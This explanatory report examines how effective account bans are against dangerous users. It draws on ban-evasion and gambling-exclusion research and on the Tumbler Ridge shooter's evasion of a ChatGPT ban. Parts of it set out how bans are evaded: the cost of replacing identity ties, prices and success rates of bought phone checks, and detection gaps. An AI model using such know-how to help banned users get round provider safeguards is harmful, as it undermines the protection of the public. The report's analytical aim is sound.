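# How effective are account bans against users who pose serious risks?

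## What an account ban can do and how its effect is measured

When a service bans an account, it closes the account and forbids the owner to come back. AI providers, the companies that run AI models and give people access through accounts, ban users who appear to be planning violence, fraud or other serious harm. Other organizations were excluding people long before AI providers existed. Casinos bar gamblers, Wikipedia blocks vandals, and social media companies remove harassers, so most of the evidence on how well exclusion works comes from outside the AI industry.

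A provider can disable an account within seconds, but the banned person still has the same intention and the answers the model has already given, and can try to open another account. How much a ban achieves therefore depends on what that person does next and on whether the service can recognise them if they return.

### What ties an account to a person

To keep someone out, a service needs something that stays the same from one account to the next. The usual candidates run roughly from the cheapest to replace to the most expensive:

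| Tie | What replacing it takes | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A few minutes | Hardly anyone |
| Network address | Little effort; it often changes by itself | Households, offices, whole campuses |
| Phone number | Cents to a few dollars | Family members, later holders of the number |
| Payment card | Another card, or a free account that needs none | Families, employers |
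| Device | The price of a device, or access to a second one | Households, schools, libraries |
| Behaviour, such as writing style | Constant effort for as long as the new account lasts | People with similar habits and interests |
| Identity document | Someone else's document or a forgery, usually a crime | Nobody, unless someone borrows or steals it |
| Face | Practically impossible | Close lookalikes |

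The order is approximate and varies with circumstances. The strength of a phone number requirement, for example, depends on the country. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* described an index of what vendors charge to pass the text-message check that many sites require at sign-up. Over the year to July 2025 the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. Passing the same check therefore cost about fifty times as much in Japan as in Britain.

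Payment cards and devices cost more to replace, and providers have begun to rely on them. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on a wave of bans, OpenAI started limiting how many paid accounts can share one device or card around 2 November 2026. Such a limit does not restrict free accounts.

Behaviour is high in the table because changing it is tiring. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) built software to recognise returning Wikipedia editors. They left out usernames because anyone can pick a new one, whereas disguising how one writes takes more mental effort. They also warn against relying on network addresses, because two people in the same place can have the same one. Ties that many people share produce more false positives, which are innocent users whom a service mistakes for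 banned ones. An identity document or a face would distinguish people far better, but to use them a service must also ask a great many harmless customers for them.

### Stopping, returning and moving elsewhere

After a ban, a person may give up, return to the same service, or pursue the same goal on another. The return rate is the share of banned people who come back to the same service. Moving to another service is called displacement, a term from criminology, where researchers worried that removing drug dealers from one street corner would only move them to the next.

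The worry about displacement seems exaggerated for ordinary crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, with 572 checks for displacement in total. The evaluators found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found that the benefit spread to places or targets the project had not covered. When crime did move, the amount that moved was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

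It would be rash to assume those figures hold for AI models. The Center's guide explains that offenders tend to move to nearby targets that require skills they already have, and a rival chatbot is a few clicks away and takes the same typed questions. The guide adds that displacement may be undetectable when offenders move to jurisdictions that supply no data. An AI provider always has this problem because it does not see what a banned user types into a competitor's model or one that runs on the user's own computer.

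Ban evasion means using another account on the same service after a ban. It is easy to confuse with sockpuppetry, in which one person secretly runs several accounts, often at the same time. To separate the two, Niverthi and colleagues count a case as ban evasion only if the person created the second account after losing the first. One thirteen-year-old in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), an interview study of how children get round age checks on social media, described both making a new account after TikTok banned her and falling back on a spare that she had made "in case". A service that inspects only new sign-ups will miss the spare, and a count based on Niverthi and colleagues' rule will exclude it.

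A banned person can also borrow someone else's account. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), which surveys AI providers' terms, treats lending an account separately from holding several. The distinction matters in practice because the phone number and card behind a borrowed account belong to someone the provider never banned. Many people with two accounts are not evading a ban. They may have one for work and one for home, or may be collecting free allowances, which can break a provider's terms without making them dangerous.

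Much of the research on exclusion concerns gamblers, many of whom asked to be excluded. In self-exclusion, a gambler asks to be barred from a venue, a site or all licensed gambling for a set time. Switzerland records both requested and imposed bans in one register. *Gambling ban* (2026), a page by the Swiss regulator FGB, reports 16,429 new bans in 2025, of which gamblers requested 8,021. Casinos impose bans on people who, for example, are heavily in debt or place bets out of proportion to their income.

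Figures from self-exclusion would be expected to overstate how well AI providers' bans work, because people who ask for a ban want it to work, at least on that day, while someone planning a fraud does not. There is little direct evidence comparing voluntary and imposed bans, and it does not settle the question. A 2024 review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, found twelve studies of voluntary exclusion and only three of exclusion by others. It also describes a follow-up of casino gamblers eight years after their exclusion, in which gambling had fallen by similar amounts among those who excluded themselves and those excluded by others. But a gambler whom a casino bars for debt differs greatly from a user who wants to hurt strangers, because the gambler is mostly a danger to himself and his family and may half agree with the decision.

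### Why a service's own records understate returns

A service can count only the returners it recognises. The share of returners whom it recognises is its detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service bans 1,000 people, that 500 of them come back, and that it catches 48% of those 500. Its records show 240 returns, or 24% of the people it banned, when the true return rate is 50%. In general:

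recorded return rate = true return rate × detection rate

The service knows only the recorded return rate. A recorded rate of 24% could mean that 24% of banned users returned and the service detected all of them, or that 80% returned and it detected 30% of them. Trends can mislead as well. If the service in the example improved its detection rate to 80% while the same 500 people came back, recorded returns would rise to 400, and the ban would seem less effective even though only detection had changed.

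Ban evasion often goes undetected. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit statistic that the site's moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. The real share is lower still if, as seems likely, Reddit's total includes only the evaders that its own systems could find. The 2024 gambling review likewise concludes that breaches (gambling during a period of exclusion) are common and that venue staff often miss them. Another review, *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs*, gives some of the reasons: staff find it hard to recognise people, change jobs often and receive only superficial training, and some casinos have little motivation to enforce the rules against paying customers.

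Undetected returners also distort research on what returners are like. The Wikipedia data that Niverthi and colleagues analysed contain only second accounts that moderators found and banned, so they omit editors who came back and either behaved well or escaped detection. False positives cause the opposite error, because each one adds a return that never happened to the records.

Asking excluded people whether they gambled avoids some of this, as long as they answer honestly. In Håkansson and Widinghoff's *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), a survey of Swedish online gamblers, 38% of the 65 who had used the national self-exclusion register said they had gambled during their exclusion. Some of that gambling would have been with operators outside the register, so it counts as displacement and would not appear in a casino's own records. Differences in what counts as a breach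 help explain why the rates in *Self-exclusion from gambling* run from 28% to 87%. The lower figure is the share of excluded German gamblers who managed to play gambling machines despite their exclusion, and the higher is the share of people under a lifetime exclusion who had gambled at all in the about six years since.

### The share of harm removed

Even a correct return rate is not enough, because people who come back may do less than before, or more. A simple measure takes this into account:

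share of harm removed = 1 − (share who return × their activity relative to before) − (share who move elsewhere × their activity there relative to before)

Suppose half of the banned people return at half their former activity, and another 20% continue at full activity on a different service. The ban has then removed 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 1) = 0.55, or 55%, of the harm, although only 30% of the people stopped. If the service instead used the 24% return rate in its records, it would calculate 68%. If the half who returned were twice as active as before the ban, the result would be −20%, meaning that the ban had increased the harm by 20%.

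Some of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that harm is proportional to activity, so a hundred questions to one model count as much as a hundred to another. If a banned person moves to a model with weaker safeguards, the ban removes less harm than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that people would have stayed as active without the ban as they were before it. Some would have lost interest anyway, and for them the formula overstates the ban's effect. The averages have to give more weight to people who were more active before the ban, and anyone who both returns and moves elsewhere has to appear in both terms, with their activity split between them. The formula covers only people who were banned, so it leaves out anyone the ban deterred and anyone who replaced a banned person in a fraud ring.

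The most serious difficulty is that harm is spread very unevenly among users. Suppose, in another invented example, that a provider bans 1,000 users. Without the ban, 999 of them would each have done one unit of harm, and the last would have done 1,000 units. The 999 stop, but the last one returns and carries on. The ban has stopped 99.9% of the users but prevented only about half of the harm, 999 units out of 1,999. A provider can't tell from the return rate how much harm a ban prevented, and the number of messages a person sends is a poor guide to the damage that person may do. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the attacker who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had returned after a ban. OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government that the company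 found the second account only after the killer's name became public.

### Impulsive, determined and organised users

A small obstacle, such as having to find another phone number, affects some people more than others. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that opportunistic offenders tend to give up when a policing project removes their usual opportunity, while career criminals look for another. People who offend for money look for something that pays about as well. Those who act out of emotion are less likely to look for another opportunity once their situation has changed.

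Delay can help a great deal when a user is acting on impulse. *Prevalence of long gun use in Maryland firearm suicides* reports that the decision to attempt suicide came within an hour of the attempt in 71% of cases, and within five minutes in 24%. Some American states impose waiting periods on gun buyers for this reason. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* concludes that waiting periods may reduce firearm suicides, but finds only limited evidence that they reduce homicides. There is therefore less reason to expect a short delay to help when the danger is to other people.

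Many attackers are determined users to whom an hour's delay matters little. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), written for the FBI, examined shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. In 77% of 34 cases, the attacker had spent a week or longer planning (Ideastream Public Media, 2018), which is enough time to open another account after a ban. These attackers were probably often in the grip of strong emotion, yet they still planned, so a provider can't predict whom a ban will deter by separating emotional offenders from calculating ones.

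Organised users, such as fraud rings and the operators of fake accounts, hold many accounts and expect to lose some, so a ban is a running cost for them. At the average prices in the Cambridge index, a thousand phone checks cost about $100 in Britain and $4,930 in Japan. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased checks, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At the American price of $0.26 per check, a buyer who had the lower success rate and paid for every failure would spend about $1.24 for each working account. A ring that earns more than that from an account before the service closes it can afford to buy another.

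## The Tumbler Ridge case: a banned ChatGPT user with a second account

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge is the best-known case of an AI provider's ban failing to keep a dangerous user out. The fullest account from inside OpenAI is O'Leary's letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, sent on 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the attack. OpenAI was under heavy political pressure and had strong reason to present itself well, so the letter's admissions are more trustworthy than its reassurances.

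### From the ban to the second account

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer the case to the police or another body that could act outside the service. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because, in O'Leary's words, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. CP24's early news report, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, adds that staff considered a referral before rejecting it.

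On 10 February 2026, nearly eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people and then herself. According to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found she had used a second account and reported that account to the police too.

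OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who try to open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violence, but it failed to recognise her. O'Leary does not explain how she got past it or when she opened the second account. If she opened it before June 2025, it would not count as ban evasion under the strict definition. Bond (2026) says in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that she created it after OpenAI deactivated the first.

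The name apparently helped OpenAI find the account, which suggests that something in its records pointed to her. Even so, catching her at sign-up may not have been easy. Searching for one known name is far simpler than comparing every new account with every banned one, and staff spend more time on a search after a mass shooting than on a routine check.

Another safeguard may have failed. OpenAI's automated systems look for violent conversations on every account, and they had flagged this user once before. Either she wrote nothing on the second account that would trigger a flag, or the systems missed what she wrote, or they flagged it and nobody connected it to her banned account. The conversations are not public, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

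### The threshold for telling the police

Before the shooting, OpenAI's published rule was that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to a company blog post quoted by CP24. Read together with the wording in the letter, the rule required the threat to be credible and the violence to be imminent.

The second condition is hard to apply to a chat log. Many attackers in the FBI study planned for a week or longer, and someone months away from acting may be dangerous without being an imminent threat. The reviewers in June 2025 may therefore have applied the rule correctly and still reached a bad result, although the people suing OpenAI dispute that they applied it correctly.

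OpenAI has since loosened the criteria. O'Leary writes that they now allow for users who may pose a risk of imminent violence but never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under this protocol if it discovered the account today, according to the letter. In an April 2026 blog post quoted by Bond, OpenAI wrote that it tells the police about conversations that point to "an imminent and credible risk" of harm to other people. This is firmer than its earlier wording, which used "may", but it still requires the risk to be imminent.

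At least some of the loosening seems to have come before the attack. According to the letter, the work with outside experts took place "several months ago" and the protocol changed over a similar period, but the letter gives no exact dates. It also does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter rule. If the new criteria were in force by the end of 2025, reviewing old cases of violence might have led to a referral while the attacker was still planning, or before she had begun.

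OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is hard to evaluate. The company made it knowing what the user went on to do, and any threshold can be lowered enough to include one past case. Judging the new threshold requires knowing how many harmless users it also includes, and the letter contains no figures on that.

### Four commitments

Two days after meeting Solomon and three other ministers, OpenAI made four commitments in the letter. First, it would keep strengthening its referral protocol with the Canadian government and experts. Second, it would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. Third, it would direct users in distress to help in their own country or region. Fourth, it would get better at detecting repeat violators, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

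The most visible progress was on the referral protocol. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to a series of safety standards and system changes after a video call with Solomon. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, the talks reportedly covered letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and help decide whether to notify the police. This would take part of the decision away from OpenAI, which is a bigger change than new criteria.

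Bond reports that OpenAI said in April it had improved how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, but the letter promised local referrals, not just better responses in general. It is unclear from the public record whether the police contacts are in place.

Of OpenAI's commitments to Canada, the one on repeat violators is the most relevant to bans and the hardest to check. The November 2026 limit on paid accounts per device or card might catch some returning users, but nothing links it to that commitment. People outside the company can't tell whether detection has improved without knowing how many returning users OpenAI catches and how many it discovers later.

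### The lawsuits

Within a month, the parents of a girl whom the attacker had critically wounded filed the first suit, alleging that OpenAI knew of plans for a mass attack (The Associated Press, 2026). The families of seven victims began suing in California on 29 April. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a claim that the company was negligent in not reporting an account that its systems had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". The April suits also accuse OpenAI and Altman of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September.

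British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then filed its own suit in California, and by November there were 41 suits in total.

The two sides agree on the outline: OpenAI flagged the account, reviewed it, banned it and told no one outside the company. They disagree about most of the rest. The main disputes, drawn from Bond and from McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, are as follows:

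| Dispute | What plaintiffs allege or argue | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers concluded in June 2025 | The user posed a credible threat to real people, and they recommended telling the RCMP | The case did not meet the threshold for referral |
| Who decided against referral | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team | The head of that team had no part in the decision, and public relations played no role |
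| Duty to warn | ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, so OpenAI had a therapist's duty to protect others | Neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and the company had no duty to warn |
| Status of the conversations | OpenAI is liable for what followed from them | The First Amendment protects them, as it protects books and video games |
| Where to hold the trial | California, where nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked | British Columbia |

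One of the complaints makes the allegation about the global affairs team "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads the team and is not a defendant, was involved. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but the apology does not establish what the reviewers recommended or whether the law required a warning.

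OpenAI's argument that the lawsuits belong in Canada is relevant to what caused the attack. In September, the company told the court that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It predicted that the suits would overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). The argument helps OpenAI by spreading the blame, but the company is right that a court could not work out why the attack happened from chat logs alone. The plaintiffs reply that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some families with little more than funeral costs.

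On 18 November OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits. At that point no court had decided whether an AI provider has a duty to warn. OpenAI is also trying to keep thousands of the attacker's messages to ChatGPT sealed. A trial would probably be the public's best chance to learn what the reviewers saw, so a dismissal could leave the most important factual question about June 2025 unanswered.

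### What Canadian authorities have done

Canadian authorities have had little success in getting the records either. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government. The province's privacy commissioner asked the company in February for information about its policies and its dealings with the attacker, opened an investigation in June when it did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

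The commissioner's investigation may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police, because it is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could influence behaviour. By late November, the commissioner's office (OIPC) had listed no findings on the case in its *Newsroom*. In May it published a joint report on OpenAI with three other Canadian privacy regulators, but according to the OIPC, that inquiry was about early ChatGPT models and whether the company had meaningful consent to use people's data.

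Parliament is considering a law that would cover chatbots. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission with powers to investigate and enforce, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The bill's most prominent measure is a temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16. That would not have affected this case, because the attacker was 18 and was using a chatbot.

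The provisions on chatbots address the problem more directly. Companies would need crisis protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). They would also have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to a summary by To Do Canada. This would let outsiders criticise a threshold, but a company could comply by publishing one as strict as OpenAI's in June 2025. CIPPIC makes a related point that age limits restrict who can use a service but don't specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

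*B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the law professor Geist criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. One member of Parliament had defended this by saying that a bill covering them all would run to 1,500 pages. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge there in support of the bill.

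### How much one case can prove

The case proves that OpenAI's system for detecting repeat violators missed someone who later killed eight people, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the system fails. If 500 people returned after bans for violence, even an excellent system that caught 99% of them would miss five. If one of those five carried out an attack, the public would see the same story, as it could if the system caught only 10%. The public hears about missed returners mainly when something terrible happens, and hardly ever hears about those the system stopped.

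It is also uncertain whether keeping her off ChatGPT would have prevented the attack. She could have used another company's chatbot or carried out the attack without one. It is disputed whether ChatGPT gave her practical help, encouraged her or made no difference, and the main evidence, the messages, is sealed. If the conversations mostly reflected intentions she already had, an effective ban would not have made her less dangerous.

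A referral might have done more, but this is also uncertain. CP24 reports that the authorities had been in contact with the attacker several times before the shooting and had apprehended her more than once under British Columbia's Mental Health Act. Another warning might therefore have changed little. But officers who already knew her were also well placed to understand what OpenAI had found, and evidence of an interest in gun violence might have led them to act differently. The public evidence doesn't show which is more likely. To prevent the shooting, a referral in June 2025 would also have needed an effect that lasted until the following February.

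If OpenAI had recognised the second account, it could have reconsidered its decision about the police. Reviewers could have read the newer messages alongside the old ones, possibly under the looser criteria. Missing the account therefore mattered even if no ban could have stopped her.

### Earlier referral and its cost to privacy

The argument for referring such users to the police earlier is that the police can do more than close an account. They can visit the user, ask about weapons or involve a doctor, and they may have information that makes an ambiguous conversation clearly alarming. Users may also never type anything that proves violence is imminent, so reviewers who wait for that proof may never refer them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that cases like this one show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring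 them to report violent threats.

But people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and most people who write about violence will never commit any. They may be writing a novel or describing thoughts that frighten them. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect their conversations to reach the police may stop asking for help. O'Leary herself presents referral as a conflict between users' privacy and public safety.

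Attacks are so rare that even careful reviewers would mostly refer harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent conversations and that five of the owners would go on to attack someone. Referring all 5,000 owners to the police would include 999 harmless people for each dangerous one. If reviewers could narrow the group to 200 and still include four of the five, the ratio would fall to 49 to one. Some people would accept that ratio if a trained officer phoned those referred, but few would accept it if police raided their homes.

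A law that forced companies to report users would raise a constitutional question in Canada too. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill's effect on Charter rights, explains that laws authorising searches must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. This standard would probably be hard to meet with a duty to report every violent conversation, and easier with one limited to cases that human reviewers consider a credible threat.

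The privacy objection is weaker for an account like the one OpenAI banned in June 2025 than for violent conversations in general. OpenAI's staff had already read the messages, judged them serious enough for a ban and discussed calling the police. Dropping the requirement of an imminent threat only for such accounts would expose far fewer people to police referral than lowering the threshold for everyone an automated system flags. A banned user's return to the service could reasonably count as one more reason for a referral, although many presumably return for harmless reasons, such as help with homework.

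## Keeping excluded gamblers out of casinos

Casinos have been turning away particular gamblers for decades, and researchers have followed some of them for years afterwards. Excluding people should be easier for casinos than for AI providers, because casino customers arrive in person with their faces visible, and gamblers who exclude themselves supply a name and a photograph.

### How an exclusion works

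Gamblers usually have to enrol in person. In British Columbia, they enrol at a casino, a counsellor's office or the headquarters of the British Columbia Lottery Corporation (BCLC), which runs the province's programme. They agree to stay away for between six months and three years, staff photograph them, and a guard often walks them out. In Mississippi, the ban covers the restaurants, theatres and hotels of every casino in the state, according to the Mississippi Gaming Commission's *Self Exclusion FAQ*. But some casinos in British Columbia let excluded gamblers attend events away from the gaming floor, as Cohen, McCormick and Davies (2017) explain in *BCLC's Voluntary Self-Exclusion Program from the Perspectives and Experiences of Program Participants*.

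Once a gambler enrols, the casino has to stop encouraging them to visit. The Missouri Gaming Commission requires casinos to take people on its exclusion list off their marketing lists, refuse them credit and cancel their loyalty points. The casino also has to recognise anyone who comes back, which mostly depends on guards remembering photographs. British Columbia's casinos also use licence plate readers. A large win gives staff another chance to identify an excluded gambler, because the winner may have to show identification to collect the money, but a gambler who only loses avoids this check. In 2005 the Las Vegas Sun's *Voluntary exclusions from casinos up sharply* reported that Missouri casinos had to check anyone who won $1,200 or more.

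Penalties for excluded gamblers who return to casinos vary more in the rules than in practice. Missouri's policy in 2005 was to arrest them for trespassing. British Columbia has refused to pay jackpots to excluded gamblers since April 2009. But Cohen, McCormick and Corrado (2011) heard of only one fine when they interviewed excluded gamblers in the province for *BCLC's Voluntary Self-Exclusion Program*. Tasmania's rules also provide for fines, but gamblers there knew that nobody issued them, according to *Investigating the use and effectiveness of the Tasmanian Gambling (Self) Exclusion Program* (Ly, 2010).

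### How many excluded gamblers return

*A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* (Kotter, Kräplin and colleagues, 2018) examined 19 studies and found breach rates from 8% to 59%. The share of excluded gamblers who stopped gambling ranged from 13% to 81%.

Most of the figures come from interviews. *Self-Exclusion Program* (Ladouceur, Sylvain and Gosselin, 2006) followed self-excluded gamblers in Quebec with telephone interviews every six months for two years. Researchers in British Columbia have run three similar studies, the latest being *A Review of BCLC's Voluntary Self-Exclusion Program* (McCormick, Cohen and Davies, 2022). Ly interviewed 29 past and current self-excluders in Tasmania about the whole period of their exclusion.

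| Study | Gamblers interviewed | Period | Returned or tried to | Share of these whom staff ever caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, Ladouceur and colleagues | 117 | First six months | 22% to 42% returned, depending on the length of the exclusion | Not given |
| British Columbia, 2007–10, Cohen, McCormick and Corrado | 128 | Up to 18 months | 34% tried | 35% to 48%, depending on the interview |
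| British Columbia, 2013–14, Cohen, McCormick and Davies | 270 | First six months | 15% tried | 46% |
| British Columbia, 2019–20, McCormick and colleagues | 96 | First six months | 11% tried | Not given |
| Tasmania, Ly | 29 | Exclusion to date | 59% gambled at an excluded venue | 71% |

Much of the variation in breach rates comes from the length of the period studied. Ly also followed ten people for the first three months of their exclusion, and one of them gambled, compared with 17 of the 29 who described a longer period. Breach rates for excluded gamblers and return rates for banned AI users therefore mean little unless the period they cover is stated.

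Many participants also dropped out of the studies. In the first British Columbia study, 169 gamblers gave a first interview, 130 a second, 70 a third and only 43 a fourth. About 44 of the 128 whom the researchers classified had tried to return. If none of the other 41 tried, the true rate was 26%, and if all of them did, it was 50%. It could be even higher, because some people may have gone back to a casino after their last interview. In Quebec, the reported breach rate among gamblers with the longest exclusions went from 22% at six months to 11% at twelve and 27% at eighteen. The share of people who have ever breached cannot fall if the same people are counted each time, so either the interviewers asked only about recent months or gamblers who had gone back were leaving the study. That group began with only about 33 people, so a few departures could change the rate a lot.

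The published rates may be too low, because people who agree to an interview may be keener to stop gambling than those who refuse. While McCormick and colleagues were recruiting, 3,911 people enrolled in the exclusion programme, and 128 of them (3.3%) completed a first interview. In British Columbia, the share of people who tried to return within six months fell from 23% in the first study to 15% and then 11%. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the pandemic closed the province's casinos during the last study, and nearly two-thirds of the follow-up interviews took place during the closure.

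Some of the variation is probably real. Enforcement differs widely among American states and gambling companies, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of self exclusion programs in reducing gambling harm*. A gambler who lives near several casinos also has more opportunities to break a ban than one who lives hours from the nearest.

A few people account for many of the attempts. In the 2013–14 study, a quarter of those who tried to return tried only once, but the average was 11 attempts, and one person reported more than 100. In the first study, 10% of the 128 gamblers tried at least once a week. None of them cut back between interviews, and all also gambled elsewhere. Cohen, McCormick and Corrado found that age, sex and ethnicity did little to predict who would try to return, so guards could not just watch for a certain type of customer.

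### What casinos miss

Verlik's 2008 survey of 300 self-excluders in seven Canadian provinces found that over half had breached their exclusion and venues had detected 48% of those. The venues' own records would have shown only about half of the true breach rate, as in the invented example earlier.

Records from an Australian programme have this weakness. Ladouceur and colleagues report that it detected 137 breachers among 933 excluded gamblers between 1996 and 2002, or 15%. The true rate would be about 31% if its venues were as good at detection as the Canadian ones, and 73% if they caught only one returner in five. Ladouceur and colleagues also criticise the Australian report for giving too little detail about its data collection.

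The detection rate for people is much higher than the detection rate for visits. If staff have a probability *p* of recognising a returner on any one visit, the probability that they recognise that person at least once in *n* visits is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the 2013–14 British Columbia study, 46% of those who tried to return said that staff had caught them at least once, but 97% had got in at least once. If each had made three visits, the formula gives a detection rate of about 19% per visit, and if each had made the average of 11, about 5%. Both figures are rough, because people made very different numbers of visits and a guard who knows someone's face will recognise them repeatedly, but a casino can catch nearly half of returners at least once while missing most of their visits.

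The pattern was the same in Tasmania. Staff caught 12 of the 17 breachers at some point, but seven of those 12 had breached several times and were caught only once. When staff noticed someone, it was usually within 10 to 20 minutes of the person's arrival. Catching a gambler on the fifth visit still limits their losses, but catching a banned AI user that late would be much less useful if they need only one long conversation to plan an attack.

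Direct tests don't rely on gamblers' memories. Meyer, Hayer and Brosowski sent test players whose names were on the exclusion register to 64 of the 750 gaming hall sites in the German state of Hesse. Staff made no entry check in 16% of attempts, and the testers managed to play in 28% of the halls. A determined gambler could try one hall after another until one let him in, so a register that fails at 28% of halls might stop very few determined people. The researchers attribute the poor results to a conflict between protecting gamblers and making money from them.

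Missouri casinos did no better at keeping excluded gamblers out. In *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues (2010) surveyed 113 people four to ten years after they had joined the state's exclusion list. Half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino succeeded. Even so, most participants gambled less and had fewer gambling problems than before they enrolled, so the researchers concluded that enrolling had helped more than enforcement had.

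Evidence from British Columbia fits this conclusion. On a scale of gambling problems from 0 to 27, the average score fell in six months from 11.9 to 2.9 among people who never tried to return, and from 13.4 to 8.6 among those who did. So even those who tried to return seem to have gambled less harmfully than before. But people tend to enrol when their gambling is at its worst, and some would have improved without a ban. Neither study had a comparison group that could be used to estimate how many.

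Fear of getting caught does not deter everyone. Cohen, McCormick and Davies interviewed 40 gamblers who had broken their exclusion agreements, and two-thirds had believed beforehand that staff had at least a 50% chance of catching them. Many went anyway because they did not mind the consequences. Embarrassment can be a stronger deterrent. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a programme covering many venues in which about a third of participants broke their agreements, and others complied mainly because they feared embarrassment. A banned AI user who opens another account at home has little reason to fear embarrassment, and usually risks losing only the new account.

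### Bans that the casino imposes

The best available comparison gives little sign that bans work less well on gamblers who did not ask for them. Such a difference would be expected if self-exclusion works mainly because people decide to change. In the long follow-up mentioned earlier, *Casino Self- and Forced Excluders' Gambling Behavior Before and After Exclusion*, Kotter, Kräplin and Bühringer (2017) questioned 187 German casino gamblers who had excluded themselves and 28 whom others had excluded, up to eight years after exclusion. The forced group had gambled more beforehand, on 4.3 days a week compared with 3.2. Afterwards, 29% of the forced group had stopped gambling and 61% had cut down, compared with 19% and 67% of the voluntary group.

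The 29% represents only eight people. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 47%, and the study could easily have missed a substantial difference in either direction. People who were still angry about their ban may also have been less willing to answer questions. The German casino association partly funded the research with an unconditional donation.

The study also found displacement. People who kept gambling did less of every kind except gambling in gaming halls, which the casino ban did not cover. The equivalent for an AI provider's ban would be a user who stops using that provider's chatbot but uses another as much as before.

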